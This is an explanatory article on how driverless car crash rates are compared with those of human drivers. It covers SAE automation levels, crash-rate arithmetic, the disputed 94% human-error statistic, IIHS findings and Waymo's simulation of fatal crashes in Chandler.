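# Idealised and Real Driverless Cars Compared with Human Drivers: The Benchmarking Fallacy

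## What is being compared: driverless cars, human drivers and crash rates

A driverless car travels on public roads with nobody driving it. Sensors such as cameras and radar detect the road and the traffic, and software controls the steering, braking and acceleration. As of late 2026, companies in the United States and China run such cars as taxis. Much of the argument about them concerns safety, particularly whether they crash less often than cars driven by people.

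Many answers to the question of whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers compare an idealised car with real people. The idealised car is the machine as its designers intend it, or as a simulation or forecast represents it, while the human drivers are those found on the road, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. The benchmarking fallacy, a convenient label rather than an established term, is to conclude from this comparison that real driverless cars are safer. The conclusion may still be true, but evidence for it has to come from cars deployed on public roads, with the software, maps, maintenance and human support that they actually have. The opposite mistake is to compare a real driverless car and all its recorded crashes with an imaginary human driver who never errs.

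### The machine

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from a global association of engineers. It has six levels, which differ in how a person and the system divide the work of driving.

| Level | Steering and speed | Monitoring the road | Taking over when something fails | Conditions |
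|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, person the other | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, who must be ready to respond | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Any that a typical driver could manage |

The distinction between Level 2 and Level 4 matters most for crash comparisons. A Level 2 car can hold its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead, but it cannot recognise every hazard, so the person in the driver's seat has to watch the road throughout and step in when necessary. Its crash record therefore reflects both the driver and the system. At Level 4 the system does all the driving, so everyone aboard is a passenger, even a person asleep in the driver's seat. If a component fails, or the car is about to leave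 the conditions it can handle, the system brings the car to a stable stop without help.

SAE International calls the hardware and software at Levels 3 to 5 an automated driving system. While engaged, such a system does all the driving without a human watching the road. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request.

In the table, "limited" refers to the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the maker designed the system. This domain can be very narrow. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car that can handle open roads and bad weather is harder to build. A higher level therefore does not mean a more capable machine, and readers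 learn little from "Level 4" unless they also know where and when the system is designed to work.

The domain can reflect business decisions as well as technical limits, since a taxi company may serve only part of the area its cars could handle. Waymo (2026), the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gave its Las Vegas service area as 24 square miles in October 2026. In the same month it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five other cities. The driving its cars do therefore changes somewhat from one season to the next.

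Manufacturers assign the levels of driving automation. According to SAE International, no test or set of tests can establish a system's level, because the level expresses what the maker intends the system to do. A system designed for Level 5 remains Level 5 when it meets a road it cannot handle, and a Level 4 system on a test car remains Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and takes over when needed. The standard disclaims any judgement of performance. This bears directly on the benchmarking fallacy, because a writer who concludes that a car drives safely without help from its Level 4 label is treating the maker's intention as evidence of performance.

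SAE International advises against the everyday terms "self-driving" and "autonomous", partly because some people use "autonomous" only for Level 5 and others use it for any level. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use SAE's own levels, and found a gap between the clarity the scheme provides and what these groups understand. They add that it is hard to propose a clearly better scheme.

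Driverless miles are the miles a car covers with no human driver in the vehicle, so the miles of a Level 4 test car with a supervisor aboard do not count. Waymo calls them rider-only miles, although the car may be empty. Using the state regulator's data for the third quarter of 2026, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger.

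### Who runs driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that it was serving 15 American cities in October 2026. It provided 15 million rides in 2025 and was providing more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. According to Hubbard's figures, California alone accounted for about 357,000 rides a week in September. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October, and Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report that the company wants five times as many within 14 months.

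Waymo also publishes its driverless mileage area by area. The total to the end of June 2026 was 271.3 million miles, in five metropolitan areas:

| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 |
| Austin | 21.1 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 |

About nine tenths of that experience comes from Phoenix and two parts of California. Newer cities such as Nashville and Las Vegas are not in the table. Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, reports that the company had passed 300 million autonomous miles by the end of October. That is a lot of driving for one company, but Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, or 300 million miles about every 50 minutes.

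Tesla's scale is harder to state because the company has announced totals without saying exactly what they include. Its Robotaxi service has run both with and without human supervisors. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that in early September 2026 Tesla announced more than one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July. On 2 December it announced ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether this total includes supervised driving or testing from before the paid service began. If it includes neither, the fleet drove about nine times as far in three months as in its whole unsupervised history up to then. Otherwise, the two totals cover different kinds of driving, and nobody outside the company can work out a driverless crash rate from the larger one.

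Counts of cars are no more reliable. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, examined Tesla's two-seat taxis without steering wheel or pedals, and found that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 on the state register in late November. A registered car is not necessarily in service. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Tesla's taxis covered more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in the autumn, but that Waymo's covered about seven times as many miles as Tesla's nationally.

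Other operators include Amazon's subsidiary Zoox, which opened a public service in Las Vegas in 2025 with a purpose-built vehicle that has no steering wheel. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis. These companies' systems and roads differ from Waymo's and from one another's, so Waymo's record does not show how safe the others are.

Calculating a crash rate requires mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage and a downloadable list of the crashes it has had to report to the federal government, so outsiders can repeat its calculations. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is listed as a research partner on Waymo's safety site, where he says he hopes other developers will publish such data too.

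### The arithmetic of a crash rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the amount of driving, which researchers call exposure and usually measure in miles. A rate is necessary because a growing fleet will have more crashes each year even if its cars drive no worse. A human benchmark is the crash rate of a specified group of human drivers, used as the standard of comparison.

An invented city shows how the pieces fit. Its residents drive 2 billion miles in a year, and police records list 5,400 vehicles in crashes that injured somebody. The human benchmark is 5,400 divided by 2,000 million miles, or 2.7 vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet covers 20 million miles in the same city, and 27 of its cars are in crashes that injure somebody. Its rate is 27 divided by 20, or 1.35 per million miles. The percentage reduction is the gap between the two rates as a share of the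 benchmark:

(2.7 − 1.35) ÷ 2.7 = 0.5, or 50% fewer.

The same result can be reported as a number of crashes avoided. At the benchmark rate, 54 vehicles would have been in injury crashes over 20 million miles of human driving. The fleet had 27, so a company could report "27 fewer" in a press release. The 54 is an estimate that changes with the benchmark.

Waymo reduces such comparisons to "4 simple counts": crashes and miles for the driverless cars, and the same for the benchmark. The counts have to be in the same units. A common mistake is to count crashes for the benchmark instead of the vehicles in them, which gives a lower rate because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Suppose the 5,400 vehicles in the invented city were in 3,000 separate crashes. Using the 3,000, which is often the number in official summaries, gives a benchmark of 1.5 per million miles. This error alone shrinks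 the fleet's apparent reduction from 50% to 10%.

The 10% is wrong, and a smaller example from Waymo shows why. Two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Now a driverless car drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet. The fleet's record is one crash in 100 miles. The driverless car looks twice as dangerous as the human drivers if its rate is compared with their combined rate of one crash in 200 miles, even though it has crashed as often as each of them.

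The remedy is to count crashed vehicles for both driverless cars and human drivers. The crashed-vehicle rate is the number of vehicles involved in crashes of a given kind divided by the miles that the whole group drove. For every million miles driven in the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing the human crash rate with the driverless crashed-vehicle rate makes driverless cars look worse than they are, so faulty comparisons do not always favour the technology.

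Counting injured people instead would introduce a different distortion. As a driverless fleet grows, its cars collide with each other more often. The injuries from such a crash are counted once, but both cars' miles count towards the fleet's total, so injuries per mile fall even if each car crashes as often as before.

Some writers invert the rate and give miles between crashes, which in the invented city is about 740,000 for the fleet and 370,000 for people. Both forms carry the same information, but differences in miles between crashes are easy to misread. Waymo quotes an example with two machines, one that goes 1 million miles per crash where the human figure is 750,000, and another that goes 500,000 where the human figure is 250,000. Each is 250,000 miles ahead of its human benchmark, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

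### Four parts of a comparison

Even with matching units, the 50% reduction in the invented city depends on what is being compared. The benchmark was everyone who drives in the city, including impaired and distracted drivers, which makes it a status quo benchmark. If the city's sober and attentive drivers crash at 1.35 per million miles, the fleet shows no reduction compared with them. The percentage would also change if every scraped bumper were counted, or if the fleet kept to quiet streets while the residents drove everywhere. If a simulation had predicted the 27 crashes, the 50% would describe an idealised car.

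A comparison therefore has four parts: which machine, which human, which crashes and which miles. People who quote a headline figure usually name none of them. When Waymo announced in September 2026 that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, the details were in the linked methodology. TheRWaymo cars were operating without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to June. The humans were all those driving passenger vehicles in the same areas, on roads other than freeways. The human crash count included an upward adjustment for injury crashes that never reach police records. The phrase "driverless cars are 82% safer" leaves out all of these details, as well as the company's name. Nobody can say whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers until all four parts are specified, and the answer can change with each of them.

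## The argument that removing human error removes most crashes

One popular argument for driverless cars makes no use of their crash records. It starts from a statistic about people:

1. About 94% of crashes are due to human error.
2. A driverless car does not make those errors.
3. It adds no errors of its own.
4. Without the human error, the crash would not have happened.

It follows that driverless cars would prevent about nine crashes in ten.

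People who use the argument usually state only the first premise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, once did so on its own website. Vice's *Famous Statistic Blaming Car Crashes on Human Error Is Wrong* quotes a page there that called the 94% figure the "critical and tragic fact" behind the life-saving potential of automated vehicles. Philipp Koopman, an engineer who works on driverless-car safety, describes a further step in Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving*: if only the other 6% of crashes would remain, driverless cars must be almost 20 times safer than people. (The division gives about 17.)

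The argument is still in use. Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing in February 2026 that human error accounts for the vast majority of crashes, and that autonomous technologies do not drive drunk or text (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz*). Both statements may be true, but neither is about how any driverless car has performed. The argument assumes an idealised car, whose qualities all come from the second and third premises.

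### What the 94% figure measures

Figures attributing more than 90% of crashes to driver error have circulated for decades. The human-factors website Visual Expert traces them to two sources, a 1979 study that put the share at 92.6% and a later NHTSA survey that produced the 94% figure. The 1979 study covered only a small part of Indiana, and NHTSA wanted a national sample for its survey.

For NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), researchers listened to police and ambulance radio from July 2005 to December 2007 and tried to reach crashes before anyone cleared the scene. A crash qualified only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance was sent, the police were still there when the researchers arrived, and at least one car or other light passenger vehicle needed towing. The researchers investigated 5,471 such crashes, which NHTSA weighted to represent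 about 2.2 million nationwide.

These rules exclude minor scrapes. They also exclude crashes in the early hours of the morning, when drunk driving is more common, so the survey probably understates impairment. It is not a survey of fatal crashes, although people often quote it as one. In testimony to a House committee in January, Fulton (2026) applied the figure "over 90%" to roadway fatalities, but added that human error is not the only reason for a crash.

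For each crash, the researchers reconstructed a simplified chain of events. They identified the event that made the crash imminent, such as a car leaving its lane, and then the immediate reason for that event, which they called the critical reason. This is often the last failure in the chain, and they normally assigned one per crash. They listed everything else, such as rain or fatigue, as associated factors. According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), researchers assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, a vehicle in 2% and the road or weather in 2%, and could not determine it in the rest.

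In both documents, NHTSA warned against the interpretation that later became popular. It wrote in 2015 that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", and that assigning it to a driver does not mean the driver was to blame.

Two of the survey's crashes show how a crash's classification depends on which link in the causal chain the researchers treated as the last. In the first, a pickup driver tried to overtake a minivan on a curving highway in the rain. Her rear tyres had almost no tread, and she felt the back of the truck slip before it spun into a concrete wall. NHTSA uses the crash to illustrate a vehicle deficiency, but the researchers gave the critical reason as a driver's decision error, driving too fast for heavy rain. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes the second crash, in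 which a Toyota travelling near the speed limit skidded on a wet downhill curve and hit a utility pole. Its rear tyres had no tread at all. The researchers gave the tyres as the critical reason and listed excessive speed for the conditions as an associated factor. Both crashes involved worn tyres, a wet curve and too much speed for the conditions, but the pickup counts towards the 94% attributed to drivers and the Toyota towards the 2% attributed to vehicles.

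The vehicle share is also uncertain because the researchers inspected vehicles only from the outside. They could see a bald tyre but would have missed many faults in brakes or steering.

Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, campaigned against the statistic and asked the Transportation Department in January 2022 to stop using it, according to TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) reports that NHTSA removed it from its materials within days. Homendy (2026) has since made the same point about aviation, calling human error a consequence of many things going wrong rather than a cause.

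An accurate first premise would be that investigators judged the last failure before the crash to be the driver's in about 94% of fairly serious daytime and evening crashes. That is still a good reason to look for ways to help or replace drivers, but the number of crashes a replacement would prevent depends on the other three premises.

### Which human errors a machine would avoid

A driverless car does not get drunk, fall asleep or look at a phone, but many of the errors behind the 94% are of other kinds. Among the crashes that NHTSA assigned to drivers, 41% involved a failure to recognise a hazard, but 33% involved a bad decision, such as driving too fast for a curve or misjudging a gap. A driverless car also has to choose its speed and judge gaps.

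In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020), Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tried to separate the errors a machine would avoid by its nature from those it would avoid only if it drove well. They sorted all the driver-related factors in more than 5,000 crashes from the NHTSA survey into five categories, instead of using only the critical reason for each crash. They assumed that driverless cars would prevent every crash that involved an incapacitated driver, and every crash in which the driver's only errors were in sensing and perceiving.

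| Category of error | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving, with no other kind of error | Distraction, poor visibility, noticing a hazard too late | 23%, prevented |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep | 10%, prevented |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41%, could remain |
| Execution and performance | Wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrection | 23%, could remain |
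| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another driver's intentions | 17%, could remain |

The assumed car prevents 33% of crashes, and the other 67% could remain. The last three rows add up to more than 67% because one crash can involve several kinds of error. For example, a crash in which the driver was both distracted and speeding could remain, because a car with perfect perception can still go too fast.

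Even the 33% estimate is for an idealised car. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains that the researchers imagined every vehicle on the road driving itself, and that preventing a third of crashes would take sensors that work perfectly and systems that never malfunction.

PAVE, an industry coalition, objected on the day the study came out. In its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020), PAVE argued that designers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws, which would raise the preventable share to 72%. That figure matches the sum of the 34% given in an early version of the study and the 38% for speeding and illegal manoeuvres.

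PAVE was right that driverless cars need not copy human habits, and the IIHS researchers agreed that the cars could avoid these crashes if designers put safety ahead of riders' wish to arrive sooner. But 72% is probably too high even for a car that always obeys the law. Mueller's breakdown of planning errors gives 23% for speeding, 15% for illegal manoeuvres, 3% for following too closely and 3% for other aggressive driving. These add up to 44%, but the whole category is only 41%, so some crashes involved more than one of these errors and are counted twice in the sum. Some speeding drivers also misjudged a gap or mishandled a skid, and a car that obeyed the limit might make the same mistakes.

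The two sides disagreed about the specification of a car that did not yet exist. Neither 33% nor 72% is a measurement, and a real fleet can do better or worse than either. A later IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that Waymo's driverless cars had a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas. That result comes from counting crashes and miles, and does not depend on any estimate of the share of crashes due to human error.

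Some crashes that investigators assign to drivers would also be hard for a machine with perfect sensors to avoid. Shetty, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*, work through a left turn across oncoming traffic. A queue of vehicles waiting to turn the other way blocks the view, so an oncoming car in the next lane and the turning car see each other only when the oncoming car is 12 metres from the point where their paths cross. To stop in time, its driver must react and brake within that distance:

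vρ + v²/2a ≤ 12

Here *v* is the oncoming car's speed in metres per second, ρ is the driver's reaction time in seconds and *a* is the braking rate. If the driver reacts quickly, in 0.7 seconds, and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the condition holds only up to about 17 miles per hour. At 25 miles per hour the driver would need about 23 metres to stop.

A driverless car making the turn faces the same distances. A sensor on its roof may have a view over an ordinary car, but not over a pickup or a lorry. The car could wait until the view clears, or take a route without the turn, as some delivery companies do. Shetty and colleagues accept that such caution is safe but say it would slow traffic, and they recommend that vehicles and junctions exchange data by radio. Without that exchange, better vision does not prevent this crash, so designers have to make the car more cautious and passengers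 have to put up with that caution.

### New errors, and the crashes that drivers prevent

The third premise, that a driverless car adds no errors of its own, is false. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to IIHS, its system had trouble identifying her at the side of the road, failed to predict that she would cross, and failed to carry out the right evasive manoeuvre. People also make these kinds of errors, but some errors are unique to machines.

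Better machines make fewer such errors, but they still make some. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 64 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver and that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. They judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10. That is a small number for the distance driven, and it is compatible with a much better record than people have, but not with a car that never errs.

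NHTSA's researchers investigated only crashes, so they could not count the times a driver prevented one. *Are Autonomous Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?*, an essay in Scientific American, objects to the 90% argument because nobody can judge how well people avoid crashes without knowing how many chances to crash they had. At the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, a driver covers about 300,000 miles for each police-reported crash. Over that distance, people brake for other drivers' mistakes, slow down for ice and guess that a child may follow a ball into the road. Removing the driver removes this crash avoidance along with the errors, and the machine has to provide it instead.

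Koopman adds that the 94% includes crashes in which something else went wrong first and the driver failed to avoid a crash that was avoidable in theory. The driver's imperfection then counts as the human error. To prevent such a crash, a machine would have to be better than the driver at handling problems that began elsewhere, and staying sober and alert might not be enough.

### Whether the crash would have happened anyway

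NHTSA's warning that a critical reason is not a cause weakens the argument less than critics of the 94% figure suppose. They often stop at that warning, but the argument requires only that the crash would not have happened without the driver's error. It doesn't depend on blaming the driver or on the error being the only cause. If the pickup needed worn tyres, rain and excessive speed together to spin, a slower driver would have prevented the crash, even with worn tyres.

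NHTSA's survey did not establish this either. The researchers recorded which factors were present but, according to NHTSA's 2008 report, did not judge whether each had contributed to the crash. The pickup's tyres were so worn that it might have spun at a lower speed too.

Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, and the critical reason is usually assigned to only one driver. Replacing the other driver with a machine doesn't remove the error. The IIHS researchers avoided this problem by assuming that every vehicle would be driverless, but real driverless taxis share the road with human drivers who can run into them.

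A short formula brings the four premises together. Let *h* be the share of crashes with a human error, *m* the share of those in which the machine would avoid the error, and *c* the share of these in which avoiding the error prevents the crash. Let *n* be the number of new crashes that the machine adds, as a fraction of the old total. Then:

share of crashes prevented = *h* × *m* × *c* − *n*

The popular argument sets *h* at 0.94, *m* and *c* at 1, and *n* at 0, which gives a 94% reduction in crashes. If the machine instead avoids the error in 70% of cases, this prevents the crash in 80% of those, and new crashes amount to 5% of the old total, the reduction is 0.94 × 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.05, or about 48%. These values are invented, but none is pessimistic. If *n* were larger than the product of the other three, driverless cars would crash more often than people.

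Studies of human crashes can supply only *h*. The other three quantities depend on the machine. For a fleet already on the road, comparing crash rates directly is easier than using the formula.

### The fallacy and its mirror

The 94% argument is a clear case of the benchmarking fallacy. It compares an idealised machine with typical human drivers, which is harmless, but then draws a conclusion about real machines. There are two kinds of machine and two kinds of human driver, and each of the four pairings is relevant to a different question.

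| | Typical human drivers | Ideal human driver |
|---|---|---|
| **Idealised machine** | How many crashes could this design prevent if it worked as intended? | How far could a perfected machine improve on the best human driving? |
| **Real machine** | Does this fleet crash less often than the people who now drive there? | Does this fleet drive as well as a sober, attentive person could? |

In the previous section's invented city, typical drivers had 2.7 injury crashes per million miles, while attentive drivers and the driverless fleet each had 1.35. Suppose the company's engineers had forecast a rate of 0.27 before the launch. The forecast rate is 90% lower than that of typical drivers and 80% lower than that of attentive drivers. The fleet's actual rate is 50% lower than that of typical drivers and the same as that of attentive drivers. All four results, one for each cell, are correct, but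 the company would commit the benchmarking fallacy if it advertised the 90% reduction as its fleet's safety record.

Teoh and colleagues distinguish between comparing driverless cars with how people actually drive, including impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, and comparing them with how well a person could drive. They call both "legitimate research questions", but add that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a fleet safe.

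The opposite error is to reject a real driverless car because it is imperfect, without asking what would replace it. The economist Harold Demsetz described the general form of this error in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), a reply to Kenneth Arrow's argument that free markets invest too little in invention. Demsetz objected to condemning an existing arrangement for any difference from an ideal one, which he called the nirvana approach. He argued that the choice should be between arrangements that could really exist. Later writers call the mistake the nirvana fallacy.

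Demsetz also criticised a related mistake, which he named after the saying that the grass is always greener elsewhere. People find that markets are imperfect and assume that government would do better, without examining how governments behave. The benchmarking fallacy is similar, in that people find that human drivers are imperfect and assume that driverless cars would do better, without examining how real driverless cars perform. Comparing two real alternatives corrects both mistakes.

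If the invented city banned the fleet and typical residents drove its miles instead, twice as many vehicles would be in injury crashes. An opponent might make the mirror error and support the ban anyway, on the grounds that it is unacceptable for a machine to do no better than attentive drivers.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices (GHSA), addressed this error in his response to the IIHS results on Waymo. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he said that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting more than 36,000 deaths a year with human drivers, and that the standard should be "progress, not perfection". This is a sound reply to anyone who would ban Waymo's cars over one viral video, but it does not help a company that has published no comparable record. A single crash can also matter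 whatever the crash rate, because it can reveal a fault that every car in the fleet shares.

Critics can demand more than "better than average" without committing the nirvana fallacy, as long as some car, driver or policy could meet their standard. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts Waymo's results but objects, in its headline, to the standard. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a comparison with medicine: a company testing a cancer drug cannot excuse deaths in its trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Regulators expect the company to limit avoidable harm during the trial, which it can do. Koopman proposes another attainable standard, a new conventional car with the latest safety systems, in place of the average car on the road, which is more than ten years old. These critics are comparing a real machine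 with an alternative that could exist, as Demsetz recommended.

### When an idealised machine is legitimate

Engineers need idealised machines to set targets, and the IIHS researchers used one to find out which abilities matter most. Such work is sound as long as it presents its conclusions as conditional on its assumptions. Some of the boldest claims about driverless cars come from philosophers and are conditional in this way.

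In *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* (2017), Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued that once driverless cars are safer than human drivers, a person at the wheel will be the moral equivalent of a drunk robot, and driving will be wrong. Bhargava and Berkey set out a fuller version in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, beginning with four conditions: driverless cars must be as easy to obtain as ordinary cars, cost about the same, serve people's purposes as well, and impose less risk of death and injury on others.

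The moral principle is that a person must not choose an option that imposes a significantly higher risk of death or injury on others when another way of reaching the same end is equally available and comparable in cost and effectiveness. Bhargava and Berkey would count a difference of even 5 or 10% as significant. They support the principle with the example of drunk driving, which nearly everyone thinks is wrong because of the risk to other people. Under the four conditions, driving an ordinary car would be wrong for the same reason, and the state could justifiably ban the sale of new ones, much as it may require vaccination.

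A critic can dispute the principle. One reviewer suggested to Bhargava and Berkey that drunk driving is wrong because it is an improper way to use a car, and that sober driving would never become one. Pointing out that today's cars fail the conditions does not refute the argument, because Bhargava and Berkey say in a note that, strictly speaking, they claim only that driving would be impermissible if the conditions held. They also restrict the argument to Level 5 cars, which excludes Waymo's taxis because they are confined to their service areas. Citing the paper to show that human driving is already wrong therefore misrepresents it.

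Bhargava and Berkey do use the 94% figure, but as a reason for optimism that the safety condition will one day hold. They cite an estimate that human error causes at least 90% of crashes, and their sources for it include NHTSA's 2015 document. NHTSA had warned against this causal reading. The conditional argument does not depend on the estimate, but the forecast that the condition will be met has less support without it.

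Evidence that the safety condition now holds has to fit the conclusion drawn from it. A ban on selling ordinary cars would affect good and bad drivers alike, so the crash rate of all current drivers is a reasonable comparison. But whether a particular person has a duty to stop driving depends on the risk that person imposes on others. In the invented city, the driverless fleet is only as safe as attentive drivers, so an attentive resident has no reason, based on these figures, to think that she endangers others more by driving than by taking a driverless taxi.

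## What simulations and forecasts assume about the machine

Simulations give much better evidence than arguments from human error, which can be made without specifying how the driverless car works. Engineers running a simulation have to specify this, because actual driving software must steer a virtual car through a particular situation. The result still depends on assumptions about the machine and the traffic around it, and forecasts of lives saved depend on such assumptions even more.

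### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) simulated how the company's software would have handled fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, which overlaps its Phoenix service area. They started with all 107 fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017, obtained usable records for 92, and dropped one of those because the road had since changed. For each of the remaining 91 crashes, they considered the first two road users to collide and kept those that a Waymo car could replace. This excluded motorcyclists, pedestrians, cyclists, heavy vehicles and cars with trailers, as well as roads that Waymo had not mapped or that had speed limits above 45 miles per hour. The final set contained 72 crashes, with 91 vehicles to replace.

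An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, the cars' data recorders. Its staff did not know that Waymo was the client or what the reconstructions were for, so they could not favour the software. For each crash, the firm produced a single account of how the vehicles moved before impact.

The researchers then identified the initiator, who first did something unexpected, and the responder, if there was one, who had to react. For example, when a driver turns left across oncoming traffic, the turning driver is usually the initiator and the oncoming driver is the responder. The initiator is not necessarily at fault. The software replaced the initiator in 52 simulations and the responder in 39.

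Replacing the driver creates a problem of timing. If the human driver was 20 miles per hour over the limit, a law-abiding car starting from the same spot would reach the junction later and might miss the other vehicle only because it was late. For most crashes with two vehicles, the researchers dealt with this as follows:

1. They worked out the path that the software would take if the other vehicle were not there.
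2. They timed the simulated car so that the two vehicles would still meet if neither reacted.
3. They started it far enough back that the other vehicle was out of range of its sensors.
4. They ran the simulation with the software free to react, while the other vehicle kept to its course whatever happened.

They ran every case five times and kept the worst outcome.

| Role of the software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
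|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In the four less severe ones, a vehicle turned left in front of it, and the software reduced the impact speed by 19% to 66%.

The 100% result mainly confirms that the software's design works when its sensors work. Most of the human initiators had run a red light, turned without a safe gap or drifted out of their lane, and Waymo designs its software not to do these things. The 82% result is more informative, because the software had to respond to somebody else's mistake. In 20 of those 32 simulations, it avoided the crash without hard braking or swerving. Waymo later tested a model of an attentive human driver on the responder crashes that did call for evasive action. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* reports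 that the model avoided 62.5% of them and the software 75%.

### The crashes missing from the sample

The Chandler study covers only crashes by human drivers, so, like NHTSA's survey, it leaves out the hazards that drivers handled safely. It also cannot include crashes that only a machine would have.

The invented city from the earlier sections shows how much this can matter. Over 100 million miles of driving by its residents, 270 vehicles are in injury crashes. Engineers reconstruct these crashes in simulation, with a new driverless car in place of each vehicle, and find that the car avoids 243 of the 270, or 90%. The car then drives 100 million miles on the same streets. It has the 27 crashes that it could not avoid in simulation, plus 300 in situations that residents handle without trouble, such as passing a parked fire engine.

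| Per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes of the kind that people have | 270 | 27 |
| Crashes that only the machine has | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 270 | 327 |

The car avoids 90% of human crashes but still crashes 21% more often than people do. More careful reconstruction would not have helped, because none of the car's 300 new crashes was in the files. The advantage disappears once the car has 243 new crashes, or about one every 410,000 miles. A small test fleet could drive for months without having one. In the previous section's formula, a reconstruction study can estimate the share of human crashes that the machine prevents, but not *n*, the new crashes it adds.

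Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that a driverless car may fail in ways that people do not, and that other drivers may misjudge what it is about to do and crash into it. For these reasons they call the simulation of human crashes "not sufficient by itself". They list other methods that Waymo uses to look for the car's own failures, including hazard analysis, simulated driving over billions of miles and gradual deployment that starts with trained operators in the cars.

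They simulate fatal crashes because such crashes are very rare. They cite estimates, one of them from RAND's "Driving to Safety", that a system would need to drive more than 10 billion miles to show statistically that it prevents deaths. A simulation can test the system on known hazards long before it has driven that far. If the software could not stop for a simulated pedestrian, the company would have good reason to keep it off the road.

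Road data can supply part of what the simulation lacks. For instance, the IIHS researchers' count of police-reportable crashes involving Waymo's cars included any that only a machine would have. But their data provided little information about deaths, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

*Replaying real life* (2021), Waymo's public account of the Chandler study, called the results "one of many indicators" of performance. But it also cited the 94% figure for human error as grounds for believing that Waymo's software could improve road safety, and said that the study helped validate that belief. The study does support part of that belief, because it shows that the software can avoid crashes like those that people cause. Road data are needed to show whether replacing the driver reduces the total number of crashes.

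### Sensors, other drivers and software versions

Waymo's simulation also modelled the car's sensors, including their range, field of view and delays, and the company checked the model against recordings from real sensors. But the model reproduced average performance, and real sensors sometimes do worse. The police had recorded dry roads in every crash studied. They had seldom recorded the surrounding traffic, so most of it was missing from the simulations, including any vehicles that might have blocked the sensors' view. Scanlon and colleagues note that the software only narrowly avoided some of the intersection crashes, and that small changes in position or speed could have turned some avoided crashes into collisions, or the reverse.

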